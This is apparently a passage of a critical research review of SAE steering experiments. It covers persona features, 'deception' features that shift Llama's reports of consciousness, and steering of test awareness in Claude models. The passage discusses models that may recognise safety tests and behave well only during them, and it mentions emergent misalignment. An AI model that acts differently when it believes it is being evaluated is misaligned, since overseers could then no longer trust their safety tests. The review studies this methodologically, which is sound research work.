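They steered by adding each feature's direction at every token, at plus or minus twice its peak activation. Steering each feature produced 72 answers to 12 prompts. A language model compared these with 36 unsteered answers, named the most consistent change and marked the answers that showed it. Danilov and colleagues checked the judge against human annotations, but the judge chose the effect after seeing the answers, so a high count doesn't confirm a prediction. A blind matching test like that of Gur-Arieh and colleagues would be stricter.

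Fifteen features made other speakers more like the Assistant. One made personas comment on how they would play the role, another made them offer help, and a third made them mention being an AI. A feature for validating the user's emotions fired in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona. Features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost all inactive in stories, firing in at most 2.2% of samples. Danilov and colleagues conclude that personas, unlike story characters, keep a core of the Assistant. They report that the main findings also hold in Llama 3.1 8B.

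Part of this pattern could have a simpler explanation in the dataset. For two of the three kinds of emotional message, the user's words were identical in the Assistant and roleplay settings. Both settings had an upset user to comfort, while in the story setting the user only asked for a story. A feature for comforting someone would therefore be active in the first two settings and inactive in the third, even if it were not specific to the Assistant. Testing stories in which one character comforts another, and personas who respond rudely to an upset user, would distinguish the two explanations. However, the steering results give some support to the authors' interpretation, since steering most of the trait features changed personas but not story characters.

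### A mode for immersion or a vivid style?

The study's most striking proposal is an "Immersive Simulation Mode", which separates writing as a character from writing as an Assistant who describes one. It rests mainly on two features in layer 9. The table shows the share of samples in which each fired at least once:

| Setting | Feature 4360 | Feature 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
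| Jamy | 100% | 100% |
| Jane | 98.3% | 45.0% |
| Robot | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Poppy | 96.7% | 100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% |
| Continuing a given story | 20.5% | 100% |

Amplifying either feature made responses more literary and mannered, and suppressing it restored the Assistant's usual way of speaking. Feature 133 also fired in 23% of the Assistant samples in some groups where the user expressed stress. The Assistant sometimes answered these messages with theatrical language and stage directions.

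Neither feature follows immersion in every setting. Feature 4360 is mostly inactive when the model continues a story, so it may respond to the request for a story. Feature 133 fires in fewer than half of the samples with Jane, although the model is playing her just as it plays the other characters. Danilov and colleagues attribute this to Jane's similarity in style to the Assistant. But we would expect the same result if feature 133 represented vivid or theatrical writing and not a separate mode.

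The researchers also ran a control with random SAE features. They computed a direction from the Assistant to the personas and measured how far steering moved the residual stream along it, then subtracted the movement that a feature's overlap with this direction would cause alone. All 11 narrative features whose suppression had brought out the Assistant moved the model the expected way. At the layer with the largest effect, the movement was between 1.0 and 3.7 standard deviations of the random control. If this is the spread between random features, 1.0 is unremarkable, since about one random feature in six would reach it. The agreement among the 11 features is more convincing than the weakest individual results. The control measures internal activity, so it doesn't show whether unrelated features would change the text in the same way.

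### Deception features and reports of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked seven commercial models to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked the models what, if anything, their direct experience was. The models reported an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Six of the seven did so in at most 2% of trials after a history task, a task about ideas of consciousness or no task.

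To find out whether such reports are roleplay, the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B with SAE features from the company Goodfire. They describe no contrast set. Labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" mark the features as relevant. In each trial, they steered with two to four of these features at once and asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" The model answered yes in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% of 50 trials when they amplified them.

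Berg and colleagues argue that if the model's claims of experience were a performance, amplifying deception should produce more of them. Since it produced fewer, they suggest the model may be roleplaying when it denies experience. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* describes the experiment as a "lie detector" test, in which models that deny being conscious think they are lying. This overstates the evidence, because a lie detector would measure the deception features while the unsteered model denies experience. The experiment instead forced the features up or down, which Bal would call a writing test. If the features are inactive during ordinary denials, the result doesn't show that those denials are lies.

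Critics have also questioned whether the labels describe what the features do, and the published answers give some reason for doubt. Under amplification, the model said that it was "simply simulating responses" and that its words were "a fabrication of awareness". A direction that promotes talk of pretence would produce such answers without making the model deceive anyone, because calling one's awareness fake is also a way to deny it. Suppressing the direction would make such denials less likely. Alternatively, amplification may shift the model towards a colder character who is less inclined to claim feelings. In either case, the label "deception" would be misleading even if the effect were large and repeatable.

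Berg and colleagues offer several replies to such objections, one of which is that the same steering affects scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model's answers were truthful 44% of the time under suppression and 20% under amplification, and suppression scored higher in 28 of 29 categories. They take this as a sign that the features may track honesty in general. But this compares two steered models, so it doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than usual. Both scores look low next to the 65% that O'Brien and colleagues measured for unsteered Phi-3 Mini, a much smaller model, although the two studies may have scored answers differently. Repeating a popular misconception is also different from deceiving someone, and a direction that makes the model less accurate would lower the score too.

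A second reply is that the effect occurs only after the self-referential prompt. With each of the three control prompts, the model did not report experience in any of the 20 trials under suppression or the 20 under amplification. This is good evidence against a general tendency to say yes, which steering can cause. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), researchers asked a model whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. The model always said no without steering, but said yes in up to 12–16% of steered answers.

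The same control result is a problem for the claim about roleplayed denials. Even with the supposed deception features suppressed, Llama denied having experiences in all 60 control trials. Berg and colleagues could answer that these denials are honest because there is no experience to report without self-reference. But they also cite the models' stock disclaimers in the control conditions as consistent with roleplay, and honest disclaimers would not support that interpretation.

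A third reply concerns safety training, which teaches models to deny consciousness. If suppressing the features undid this training, the model should also produce more violent, toxic or sexual content. It didn't, with average ratings between 1.00 and 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. This makes a general loss of safety training unlikely, but the authors acknowledge that suppression could still weaken the model's tendency to deny consciousness specifically. Amplifying the features raised the toxicity rating from 1.00 to 2.05, so they also affect behaviour unrelated to reports of experience.

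The strongest rival explanation for the claims themselves is that the model reproduces the way people write about their own minds. If the model doesn't represent this as pretence, suppressing deception wouldn't prevent it. Berg and colleagues mention this possibility, and *The State of AI Consciousness Research* (2026), a survey that grew out of a talk by Berg, also says that the experiment doesn't rule it out.

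### The control the deception experiment lacks

The paper reports no steering with random or unrelated features. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) includes this control for transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate what a part of the model computes. It steers in the same way with random groups of as many features as the target group, and uses the results as the range to expect by chance. For Llama, one could steer with 200 groups of two to four unrelated features and check whether any produces a gap of 80 percentage points between suppression and amplification.

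Even a clear result against random groups would leave the label in question. Three inexpensive tests would address it:

- Ask the reverse question, "Do you lack subjective experience?", to separate the content of the answer from the words "yes" and "no".
- Measure the features while the unsteered model denies experience, and while it tells a lie that a prompt has instructed it to tell.
- Steer with the features in a task where the model has stated the truth beforehand and could gain something by lying.

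The 100 trials also share one opening prompt and one final question, so the paper's tiny p-value gives little indication of how the result would change with other wording.

*The State of AI Consciousness Research* describes a follow-up that Berg, Keeling and Street are preparing. When they amplified features related to sincerity, two copies of Llama in conversation began to describe their own consciousness, as two copies of Claude do without steering. Amplifying features for sycophancy or agreeableness didn't have this effect, which makes sycophancy a less likely explanation. But a "sincerity" direction may just promote heartfelt first-person language, which would lead to similar conversations. The original experiment has become harder to repeat because Goodfire has deprecated its SAE interface and API, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse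 Autoencoders*.

### Steering a model's recognition of tests

A model that recognises a safety test might behave well only during the test. Developers check for this by weakening the model's internal representation of being tested and repeating the safety tests. They report the results in system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities and risks. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses such experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Avoiding Steering Awareness by Optimizing Steering*, Anthropic describes inhibiting vectors related to evaluation awareness and measuring a range of alignment-relevant behaviours. It calls the overall effect modest.

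*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness in reasoning models can change how they respond to harmful requests. Such a change shows that the direction affects behaviour, but the change could have several causes.

The first is general disruption, which researchers can test for by steering with random vectors of the same size or with vectors for unrelated concepts. The quoted summary of the Opus 4.6 results mentions neither control, and a modest effect is hard to interpret without results from them.

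Another possibility is that the direction represents something that usually accompanies tests. Comparing benchmark questions with casual prompts mostly finds differences in format, as the discussion of contrast sets showed. Safety tests also tend to contain suspicious or ethically loaded situations. Inhibiting a direction for "something is wrong here" could make a model misbehave more because it no longer detects the harm, and the model would then also misbehave more in real use. Researchers could check this by asking the steered model whether the proposed action is harmful. If its answers remain accurate and only its behaviour gets worse, recognition of the test is a better explanation.

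*Avoiding Steering Awareness by Optimizing Steering* points out that a model can sometimes detect an intervention on its activations, and that researchers can't tell whether this detection affected the results. This is a particular problem in test-awareness experiments, because signs of tampering could lead the model to infer that it is being tested.

A small effect is also ambiguous, because the model could behave much the same whether or not it recognises a test, or the vector could have captured only part of the recognition. A drop in how often the model mentions being tested doesn't show which explanation is right, since the steering may only suppress the mentions. A better check is to ask the steered model to sort tests from ordinary use, with both in the same format.

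### Evidence supplied and missing

| Claim | Evidence supplied | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| A "toxic persona" feature drives emergent misalignment | Steering works in both directions, and the researchers chose the feature before labelling it. Steering with it makes bad advice easier to predict. | The effect of setting the feature to zero in misaligned models, and a test with kindly personas and with toxic text that has no persona |
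| Personas keep a core of Assistant features | Features survive rewording, steering changes personas but mostly not story characters, and random features serve as a baseline for internal shifts. | Stories in which characters comfort someone, and blind tests of the labels |
| Deception features control reports of experience | Answers change from 96% to 16% yes after one prompt, and three control prompts show no effect. | Random and unrelated features, an unsteered TruthfulQA score, and the features' activity during ordinary denials |
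| Recognising a test changes a model's behaviour | Behaviour changes when researchers steer representations of being tested. | Control figures alongside the quoted Opus 4.6 summary, and a direction shown to separate tests from their format and from signs of harm |
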